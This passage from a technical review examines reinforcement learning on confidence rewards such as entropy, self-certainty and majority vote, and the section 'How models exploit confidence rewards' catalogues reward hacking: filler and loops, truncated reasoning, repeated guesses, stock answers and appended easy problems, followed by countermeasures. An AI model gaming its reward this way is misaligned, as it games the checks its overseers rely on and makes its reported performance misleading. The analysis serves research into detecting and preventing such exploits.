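Agarwal and colleagues report much more favourable results. EM-RL was competitive with GRPO on most mathematics and coding tests, and its token-entropy version scored slightly higher on average than its log-probability version. EM-RL beat GRPO on the LeetCode programming problems and on two mathematics sets, Minerva and AMC.

Several design differences could explain this. Their sums penalise extra tokens, so repetition doesn't raise the reward. They sampled only four responses per problem, and He and colleagues found in their tuning that smaller groups delayed collapse. They subtracted the average reward of the other responses in the group without GRPO's scaling, so small differences in confidence stayed small. They also included a drift penalty, but its weight was only 0.001, and they report that it didn't affect entropy minimization.

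The most important difference is probably that they used early stopping, ending each run based on its performance on a validation set. The results therefore show peak performance and leave out the decline that follows. So entropy rewards can work, as they claim, and still eventually fail, as He and colleagues claim. But if the validation set has known answers, early stopping adds some labels to a method that otherwise needs none.

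Agarwal and colleagues also report smaller gains on mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen2.5 did poorly on a task that requires reasoning about individual people's values, and entropy minimization did not improve its performance. They conclude that the method needs a model that can already do the task and whose confidence tracks correctness.

### Gains from formatting

To study where the early gains come from, Zhang and colleagues trained models in steps of 128 problems, with self-certainty, token entropy or average log-probability as the reward. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined. In some runs it collapsed, with extremely large gradients and a sudden drop in response length.

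They sorted the MATH-500 responses of Qwen2.5-3B by whether the answer was right and whether it was in the required format.

| Step | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | Wrong answer, right format | Wrong answer, wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 169 | 36 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 204 | 2 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 233 | 2 |

A grader that accepts only boxed answers would count an increase from 260 to 288 correct answers by step 20. But the number of correct answers in any format went from 291 to 289, so the model had learned to box its answers without getting more of them right.

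Zhang and colleagues write that the number of right answers then drops to 235 by step 40, but in their table the counts for right answers add up to 261 and those for wrong answers to 235. They seem to have swapped the two totals. If so, the loss is 30 right answers instead of 56, and the strictly graded score returns to its starting value.

They explain both the rise and the fall with *transitional words* such as "but", "wait" and "because", which tend to have high entropy. Under self-certainty, the frequency of these words in Qwen3-1.7B's responses fell steadily from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps. With fewer of them, a response reaches its answer sooner, which helps at first. Later, the model settles on its first idea even when that idea is wrong.

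They also argue that a model needs high initial entropy to benefit. To test this, they averaged the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, then trained each blend on self-certainty. Blends with an initial entropy of at least 0.489 improved, while those at 0.436 or below hardly improved. But adding more of the instruction-tuned model also makes a blend better at following the answer format. If most of the early gain comes from better formatting, blends that already format their answers correctly have little to gain, whatever their entropy.

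He et al. raise another objection to the entropy explanation. In their majority-vote runs, base models collapsed sooner than fine-tuned models from the same family, despite having higher entropy. The explanation could still hold, since a model can gain a lot in the first 20 steps and still collapse early. But these runs show that high initial entropy is a poor guide to how long training can safely continue.

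### Is self-certainty the most stable reward?

He and colleagues found that self-certainty was one of the two most stable rewards. In the main experiment by Jin and colleagues, training on it gave the lowest final accuracy of the four rewards, but it was the best on Qwen3-4B. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* cites evidence that training on self-certainty can make entropy collapse.

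Training time doesn't explain the conflict. The distilled model's accuracy had fallen to 9.3% by step 200, while the base model trained for about 266 steps of the same size without collapsing. Jin and colleagues used 16 responses per problem instead of eight, but this difference is less likely to explain the conflict given that He and colleagues found self-certainty stable at every group size they tried. They also found it insensitive to the number of updates per batch, which was two for Jin and colleagues and one in He and colleagues' default runs.

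This leaves the task and the starting model. He et al. trained the same distilled model on mathematics with the majority vote as the reward, and more than 80% of its rewards stayed correct throughout. For a comparable base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that share fell to nearly zero by step 200. So the distilled model was more robust than the base model when the reward depended only on the final answer, but it deteriorated quickly when the reward depended on every token.

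One plausible reason is the length of the distilled model's traces. It spends thousands of tokens rechecking its work and changing its approach, which lowers its average confidence. It can raise the score quickly by leaving these steps out, even though they help it solve problems. A base model probably writes fewer of them, so training on the same reward removes less. No published experiment isolates this factor. Training a base model and its distilled version on self-certainty with the same problems and settings would do so.

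### Do averaged rewards lengthen or shorten text?

In experiments by He and colleagues, rewards that average token entropy or log-probability encouraged a model to pad its responses with repetition. Jin and colleagues used the same formulas and saw responses shrink to about a seventh of their original length or less. A model can improve an average by adding predictable tokens or by removing unpredictable ones, so both outcomes are possible.

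Suppose a response has 800 tokens with zero entropy and 200 with an entropy of 1.5 each, for an average of 0.30. Adding 1,000 zero-entropy tokens halves the average to 0.15, and so does deleting 111 of the uncertain tokens. The resulting responses have 2,000 and 889 tokens but receive the same reward.

The token limit can determine whether a model lowers its average entropy by adding predictable padding or by removing uncertain passages. At 7,300 tokens, the distilled model had room for about 900 more, and even perfectly predictable padding would have lowered its average entropy by only 11%. Removing uncertain passages was far more effective. Once responses are down to 1,000 tokens, padding becomes more effective, because padding them to the limit could lower the average by 88%.

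This would also explain a puzzling result from Jin and colleagues, who varied the group size and measured response length at the end of each run.

| Reward | 8 responses per problem | 12 responses | 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Under 1,400 tokens | Under 1,400 | About 8,100 |
| Average log-probability | 1,340 | 1,080 | About 8,000 |
| Probability disparity | 1,380 | 950 | About 8,180 |
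| Self-certainty | 3,000 to 3,200 | 3,000 to 3,200 | Under 650 |

With 16 responses, training on three of the rewards ended with text that ran almost to the length limit at steps 150 to 170. In the main experiment, which also used 16 responses, the model trained on the same rewards produced about 1,000 tokens or fewer at step 100. Jin and colleagues don't explain the difference. The model may have shortened its text first and padded it later, or the figures may come from separate runs.

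On the first reading, the amount of training would matter more than group size. The self-certainty runs with smaller groups stopped after 70 or 80 steps, and if the other small-group runs were similarly short, they may have ended before the padding began. A separate test, in which the program went over each batch three times, also supports this reading. Responses under token entropy reached the limit by step 103, and those under probability disparity by step 79. Average log-probability was an exception, with responses still short at step 103.

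Self-certainty never produced the long responses, even after 200 steps, perhaps because predictable filler doesn't always raise it.

Oddly, the models that wrote up to the length limit were often more accurate than those that wrote short responses. Training with token entropy as the reward ended at 13.9% accuracy with 16 responses per problem and about 13% with fewer. Perhaps the models wrote the program before the filler, so the filler wasted tokens without spoiling the answer.

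The drop in length that Zhang and colleagues observed fits the same pattern if their models produced long traces before training. They call Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B base models, but He and colleagues use the name Qwen3-1.7B for the instruction-tuned release and add "-Base" for the base model. Both Qwen3 models also used transitional words more than seven times as often as Qwen2.5-3B. If these were the instruction-tuned versions, their outputs contained a lot of hesitant text that training could remove.

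### Would any reward have worked on Qwen?

Nearly all of these experiments use Qwen models, which sometimes improve even when the reward is meaningless. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, describes the best-known case, in which training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Most of the gain from random rewards disappeared on AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo2 models trained on random rewards improved little or got worse.

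One of the three competing explanations the review lists is *contamination*, meaning that the model saw the test problems during pretraining. When researchers showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this explanation by training the same Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems that it couldn't have seen. Accuracy rose steadily with correct rewards, but training was unstable with random rewards.

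Another explanation is that *clipping*, which GRPO uses to limit the size of each update, may favour responses to which the model already assigns high probability, so that even random rewards reinforce its existing behaviour. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy. Clipping has no effect when training makes only one update per batch, as in the default runs by He and colleagues, so it can't explain their early gains.

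The remaining explanation is that a strong model of any family can improve under random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers some support. It used random rewards to train an OLMo-2 model on strings of random tokens, with or without an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. After 500 steps, accuracy differed sharply between the two conditions, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The instruction apparently prompts useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

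This objection applies most strongly to the mathematics results of Agarwal and colleagues, because they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and included MATH-500 among their tests. Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy rose and then fell for every model except a Qwen2.5-Math model, whose accuracy kept increasing. They attribute this to the model's knowledge of mathematics, but familiarity with the test problems could have the same effect.

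Contamination is less of a threat to comparisons between rewards, since each reward in a study is used to train the same starting model and the trained models are given the same tests. It could still hide early differences, because if almost any update makes memorised answers easier to retrieve, all the rewards will seem to work for the first few dozen steps. It does not as easily explain the later differences, such as very short answers under one reward and repetition under another.

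## How models exploit confidence rewards, and the countermeasures

Reward hacking often produces degenerate text, but such text alone doesn't prove that a model is exploiting its reward. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, which calls its self-certainty method Intuitor, also reports training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on random rewards of 0 or 1. The output degenerated severely, even though the rewards didn't depend on the text. When a model exploits its reward, the reward keeps rising while accuracy falls. Yang and colleagues recommend evaluating the feedback separately from the model's ability, which here means checking whether high-scoring responses are still the correct ones.

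### What the model writes, and why it pays

*Filler and loops* raise averaged confidence scores because predictable tokens pull the average up. In the logs, response length climbs toward the limit, the share of repeated text grows and entropy approaches zero. In an extreme case from the Intuitor paper, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with negative token entropy as its reward produced the same character whatever the prompt after a few updates. The model already wrote a good deal of repetitive text before this training. (The formula printed for this reward has the wrong sign. Rewarding high entropy would have produced random text, so the code was presumably right.) When Jin and colleagues trained on only 279 problems, probability disparity led to a repetition ratio of 0.18, compared with less than 0.05 for the other rewards.

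*Truncated reasoning* raises the reward when the reward is response probability or summed log-probability. It also raises averaged scores if the model leaves out the passages where it is unsure. Responses get shorter and use words like "wait" less often. With summed log-probability as the reward, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses rapidly became shorter and less accurate.

If only the final answer is scored, a model can also raise its confidence by stating a guess and then repeating it. In the "7 + 5 =" example, the model gives "12" a probability of 0.644. If it writes "It's 12, so the answer is 12", the second "12" might have a probability of 0.99, and only that one counts. A repeated guess can therefore score as high as a full derivation, even when the guess is wrong. In the logs, the answer would appear progressively earlier in the response, with confidence near 1 whether it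 is right or wrong. RLSF doesn't test this, because its confidence scores come from a frozen copy of the model.

A model that gave *a stock answer* to every question would satisfy any agreement reward. Suppose eight responses to a hard question give seven different answers, and only "0" appears twice. A majority-vote reward gives the two "0" responses an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. The correct answers to hard questions differ, so learning one rarely helps with the next, but "0" could be rewarded on all of them. Once every response is "0", all the advantages are zero, so the reward does nothing to move the model away from that answer.

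In the logs, the majority reward would be near 1, with few distinct answers across questions. In the fixed-label test by He and colleagues, the reward reached its maximum and accuracy on other test sets dropped to zero. Those two results are compatible with this pattern, but we can't tell from them which answers the model gave.

*Easy substitution* means that the model adds a simpler problem to its response, or answers one in place of the question. Almost all of the solution to a familiar problem is predictable, so it raises an averaged score much as filler does, but a repetition count may miss it because the text is new. Bad questions can cause this. The Intuitor paper reports that when the training data includes incomplete questions, the model may become more confident in writing its own problem-like text than in answering. This usually caused only minor losses on benchmarks, and the models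 recovered quickly on cleaner data.

### A frozen scorer and an updated one

The clearest case of easy substitution comes from an experiment in the Intuitor paper that varied which model computed the score. In one run, a frozen copy of the base model computed the self-certainty of every response. In the other, the current version of the model scored its own responses. Each update used 224 responses instead of the usual 896.

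With the frozen scorer, the model began exploiting the reward around the hundredth update by appending another problem and its solution after answering the question. Response length rose sharply and validation accuracy collapsed at the same time. Training remained stable with the updated scorer.

The appended problem raises the average self-certainty, as filler does. For example, if a solution scores 17 and an equally long appended problem scores 20, the average rises to 18.5. Grading may explain some of the lost accuracy. A program that reads the last boxed answer would grade the appended problem instead of the original, and a response that hits the token limit may never finish. The drop in accuracy could therefore overstate how much mathematical ability the model lost.

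A frozen scorer gives the appended problem the same bonus over an ordinary solution for the whole run, while updating the scorer can shrink that bonus. If training raises self-certainty on ordinary solutions from 17 to 19.5, the appended problem adds 0.25 instead of 1.5. Differences between solutions may then affect the reward more than whether a response has something appended.

This would explain the result, but two effects work against it. GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, so a bonus of 0.25 counts as much as one of 1.5 if the responses otherwise score alike. Also, the more often the model writes solved problems, the more predictable they become to an updated scorer, though not to a frozen one. This could raise their score from 20 to 22 and restore most of the gap. Updating can therefore weaken an exploit or strengthen it, depending on which kind of text becomes predictable faster.

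In one case from the same paper, updating the scorer wasn't enough. Even before training, Qwen2.5-7B tended to solve the given problem and go straight on to an unrelated one. Intuitor's original settings, with the updated scorer, made this worse as training went on. The researchers then kept the updated scorer but simplified the prompt, reduced the learning rate and increased the group size from 7 to 16 (the paper's table of settings says 14), and training ran smoothly. They made all three changes at once, so it is unclear which of them helped.

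The prompt may matter a lot here. The 3-billion-parameter model's prompt included an explicit instruction to stop right after the boxed answer, which rules out the kind of extra text that the frozen-scorer run ended up adding.

Stability against one exploit is also little evidence of stability against others. Jin and colleagues computed self-certainty from the model in training, and its responses still became very short. The Intuitor paper reports "no signs of reward hacking" in its own models, partly on the evidence that self-certainty separated correct from incorrect MATH-500 responses better after Intuitor than after GRPO. Jin and colleagues found the reverse on programming problems, and both comparisons pool responses to different questions. Intuitor's main training runs on the two smaller models also lasted only 58 updates, although each update used four times as many responses as in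 the scorer experiment.

A more direct test would be to append solved problems to finished responses and score the results with the frozen model and several later checkpoints. If the bonus disappeared under the later checkpoints, that would support the claim that updating removes the exploit.

### Which measures allow which exploits

In the table, "observed" means that a training run with that reward produced the exploit, and "derived" means that the formula would reward it. "Not found" means that neither the formula nor these training runs show evidence of the exploit.

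| Measure | Filler and loops | Truncated reasoning | Easy substitution | One output for every question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | Observed | Observed | Derived | Observed |
| Average log-probability | Observed | Observed | Derived | Derived |
| Average probability disparity | Observed | Observed | Derived | Derived |
| Self-certainty | Derived | Observed | Observed | Derived |
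| Response probability, summed log-probability | Not found | Observed | Derived | Derived |
| Summed token entropy | Not found | Derived | Derived | Derived |
| Confidence in the final answer only | Not found | Derived | Derived | Derived |
| Answer share, majority vote | Not found | Derived | Derived | Derived |

The observed case in the table's last column is the repeated character, which is a stock output but barely counts as an answer. Under self-certainty, repetition increased slightly in the runs by Jin and colleagues, but this wasn't padding, because the responses were getting shorter. For summed scores, easy substitution means replacing the question with a simpler one, since adding a second problem can only lower the score. Under agreement rewards, it means that all the responses drop the same difficult condition and then agree on the answer.

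The bottom two rows have no observed cases, but this is only weak evidence in their favour. Few experiments have trained a model directly on answer-only confidence. Majority voting has been tested far more, and it does collapse, but it's impossible to tell from the usual logs of reward, accuracy and entropy whether the model is giving the same stock answer to every question or a separate wrong answer to each.

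### Countermeasures without a correctness signal

*Length normalization* removes the reward for short text but creates one for padding. The Intuitor paper tested both summed and averaged log-probability as rewards. The sum made responses collapse in length, while the average made them too long, and training soon became unstable. The paper tested the sum on the 3-billion-parameter model and the average on the more repetitive 1.5-billion-parameter model, so the difference may partly reflect the models, but both results match what the formulas reward.

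*A repetition penalty* lowers the reward when a phrase occurs more than once. It should stop word-for-word loops, but it wouldn't prevent paraphrased restatements or appended problems, which are mostly new text, and it doesn't discourage short answers. It could also penalize necessary repetition, such as expressions in a proof or variable names in a program.

*A drift penalty* gave mixed results when Jin and colleagues compared runs with and without one:

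| Reward | Final accuracy and length, no penalty | Final accuracy and length, *β* = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 9.3%, 607 tokens | 13.0%, 1,460 tokens |
| Token entropy | 13.9%, about 8,100 | 12.7%, 1,038 |
| Average log-probability | 13.9%, about 8,000 | 14.2%, 1,170 |
| Probability disparity | 13.3%, about 8,180 | 14.1%, 1,170 |

They conclude that the penalty prevents responses from growing to the length limit. With three of the rewards, though, the model switched to another exploit, writing short responses. The runs also ended at different points. The self-certainty figures come from step 200 without the penalty and step 80 with it, which could explain much of the difference between them.

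In the Intuitor paper, the penalty mainly protected skills that the training didn't cover. After training on mathematics, the model scored 8.1% on LiveCodeBench without the penalty and 15.3% with *β* = 0.005, compared with 9.3% before training. On MATH-500 the two settings differed by only 1.4 points.

A drift penalty has little effect on bad habits that the original model already has. Suppose the original model goes on to a second problem 5% of the time. If the trained model does so every time, the divergence is log 20, or 3.0 nats, for the whole response. At *β* = 0.005 this is a penalty of 0.015, which is tiny compared with advantages of around 1. The penalty is much larger for text that the original model would almost never write.

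*Larger groups* give a steadier estimate of the average score but don't change the score itself. Doubling Intuitor's group size from 7 to 14 raised accuracy from 79.2% to 81.4% on GSM8K and from 61.2% to 64.4% on MATH-500. But He et al. found that larger groups made most of the other rewards collapse sooner.

A larger group is also more likely to contain an exploit, and gives it a larger advantage. If 1% of responses have an appended problem, a group of 7 has about a 7% chance of including at least one, and a group of 16 has about a 15% chance. If one response scores higher and the rest tie, its advantage is 2.4 in a group of 7 and 3.9 in a group of 16.

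*Higher sampling temperature* produces more varied responses, which might slow the drift toward a single kind of output. Jin et al. recommend it in their introduction, but in their own experiments, final accuracy was 0.8 to 1.8 points lower at temperature 1.2 than at 0.8 with all four rewards, and three of the four models ended with responses of under 800 tokens. He et al. found that a temperature of 1.2 delayed collapse under most confidence rewards in a base model trained on mathematics. At best, a higher temperature delays collapse, and none of these results show that it blocks a particular exploit.

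*Novelty terms* give a bonus to responses that differ from the others in their group, which should discourage loops that every response shares. If the bonus is for unusual wording, the model could still reach the same stock answer in different words, or append a different solved problem each time. A bonus for unusual answers would conflict with a majority vote, which rewards agreement. The most novel text is often nonsense, so the bonus needs some other signal to keep responses sensible.

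*Early stopping* can end a run before an exploit takes over, though it doesn't block any exploit. It is hard to know when to stop, because a step count that is safe under one set-up can be too late under another. In the main runs by Jin and colleagues, accuracy peaked between steps 30 and 50. When the program went over each batch three times, accuracy peaked around step 20 under all four rewards, then fell to 8.3% under token entropy.

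The confidence reward keeps rising, so researchers can't use it to decide when to stop training. Response length is also an unreliable warning sign, because shorter responses probably produced some of the early gains. Researchers therefore need a small validation set with known answers, which is a correctness signal.

### Keeping a correctness signal

Using an answer key to restrict confidence bonuses to correct responses can limit the damage. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *ETR* with an *entropy-trend reward*. They want shorter reasoning traces in which entropy falls over the course of the trace without being low everywhere. A wrong response gets −1, while a correct one gets 1 plus a weighted bonus for the trend.

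To compute the bonus, a program splits the trace into steps at blank lines and records the entropy *H<sub>t</sub>* of the next-token distribution after each step. Simply adding up the decreases would give the first entropy minus the last, whatever happened in between. Xiong and colleagues instead keep a running trend, in which 90% of the previous value carries over to the next step, and add up its values:

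$$S_t = 0.9\,S_{t-1} + (H_{t-1} - H_t), \qquad R = \sum_{t=2}^{T} S_t$$

They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 7,000 mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy in percent with and without the correctness part of the reward. GPQA is a set of expert-level science questions.

| Reward | AMC23 | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | Tokens on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.0 | 43.3 | 85.0 | 24.2 | 4,200 |
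| Trend and correctness | 87.5 | 56.7 | 90.6 | 37.4 | 1,500 |
| Trend only | 65.0 | 23.3 | 78.6 | 29.8 | 700 |

Without the correctness signal from the answer key, the model cut its reasoning short and lost accuracy on all three mathematics tests. Accuracy on GPQA improved, perhaps because the original model's traces averaged 11,300 tokens there and often hit the 16,384-token limit. So the correctness signal, rather than the trend reward, prevents truncated reasoning.

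The formula also leaves room for padding. Rearranging the sum gives

$$R = \sum_{t=2}^{T} 0.9^{\,T-t}\,(H_1 - H_t)$$

Every step with lower entropy than the first adds to the bonus. For example, a trace with entropies of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2 has a bonus of 1.25, and a fourth step that leaves the entropy at 0.2 raises it to 1.93. The formula therefore rewards extra steps even after the model is confident, contrary to what Xiong and colleagues expect. A model could also increase its bonus by making its first step more uncertain.

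Their traces nevertheless became much shorter, possibly because the bonus counts steps, not tokens, so many brief steps can earn it. This would fit their finding that the trained model kept its steps short and their number moderate.

In *R3*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use entropy only when every response in a group is wrong, so the answer key can't distinguish between them. They then rank the responses that the length limit cut off. One response ranks above another if its most uncertain tokens have higher entropy and its average entropy is lower, which they interpret as exploration at a few decision points and stability elsewhere. Because the score is never used in a group that contains a correct response, it can't rank a confident mistake above a right answer. But a repetitive loop with a few very uncertain tokens would also meet both criteria, and cut-off responses are likely to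 include loops.

Adding confidence and correctness rewards is less safe than giving correctness priority. The Intuitor paper reports that training with equal weight on the advantages from self-certainty and the answer key gave 63.2% on MATH-500, compared with 63.6% for the answer key alone and 61.2% for self-certainty alone.

Suppose four of eight responses are correct, and one of the wrong ones has an appended problem that raises its self-certainty. The other seven have equal self-certainty. The wrong response with the appended problem gets a combined advantage of +0.82, while each correct response gets +0.31, so training reinforces the exploit more than twice as strongly as a right answer. Under Xiong and colleagues' rule, the exploiting response would get −1 and no bonus.

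Using the signals one after the other seems to work better. One pass of self-certainty followed by one of GRPO with answers reached 67.2% on MATH-500, against 64.4% for two passes of GRPO. The gap amounts to 14 problems, and on GSM8K it was only 0.4 points, so the advantage is uncertain. Jin and colleagues found no benefit on programming problems, where starting with 50 steps on a confidence reward never beat GRPO from scratch.

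The switch to GRPO also has to come early. After 105 steps of training with average log-probability as the reward, which had reduced entropy the most by then, GRPO briefly brought accuracy to 13.9% before it fell back to 12.9%. The model's responses may already have been so similar that few of them got different scores when graded against the answer key.
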